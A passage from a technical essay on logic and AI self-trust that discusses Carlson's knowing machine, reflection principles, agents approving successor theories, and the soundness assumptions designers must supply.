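Carlson's result is compatible with Gödel's theorem. The machine knows that it does not know 0 = 1, but it would need to know its own code to turn this into the arithmetical sentence Con(T). For the same reason, its belief in its own truthfulness does not help it approve a copy of itself. It can read the copy's code, but it cannot tell that the copy's theorems are the ones it believes to be true.

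Suppose the designers later tell this machine which program it was. It adds the axioms that connect K with e, where K still refers to what it knew before. These axioms are true. Together with the machine's earlier belief that it is truthful, they imply uniform reflection for everything e lists. The machine has climbed one step, so e no longer lists everything it knows. Recognising a theory as one's own can therefore justify a step up, but only for a machine whose designers have already given it the belief that it is truthful.

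Alexander extends both options to infinite families of theories arranged in a well-founded order, meaning one with no endless descent. In one kind of family, each theory states the code of every member and the truthfulness of those below it. In another, each also states its own truthfulness, but states the codes only of those below it. Both arrangements fail for orders that are not well-founded if the theories can express which programs stand for computable ordinals and contain some basic facts about them. If the theories cannot express this, some orders that are not well-founded do work, but Alexander's proof does not produce an example.

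### What the designers have to supply

A line of agents that only descends does not need the licence, because the designers give the first agent a theory T(a) and each agent already has the reflection axioms for its successors' theories. Here the assumptions about the base, the licence and the notation matter only because they give the designers reasons to believe that T(a) is sound. An agent that climbs also uses the licence as a rule in its program.

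How much trust the designers can justify depends on why they accept the base theory. If they accept PA because they think its axioms describe the natural numbers, that belief also supports PA's soundness, since induction on proofs shows that every theorem is true if the axioms are. If they accept it because its theorems have served engineers well, their evidence comes from the theorems engineers have used. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that accepting a theory merely as an instrument still carries commitments, but weaker ones than accepting it as a foundation. Designers who accept PA in this way have less reason to let an agent trust every theorem its successor may find.

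A more restricted goal requires weaker assumptions. For Π1 goals, it is enough to believe that the first theory is consistent, and for Π2 goals, that it is 1-consistent.

The agent cannot judge for its designers whether its theory is sound. Its failure to find a contradiction would not show that the theory is sound, and if it ever reported a proof of the theory's soundness within the theory itself, the designers should switch it off.
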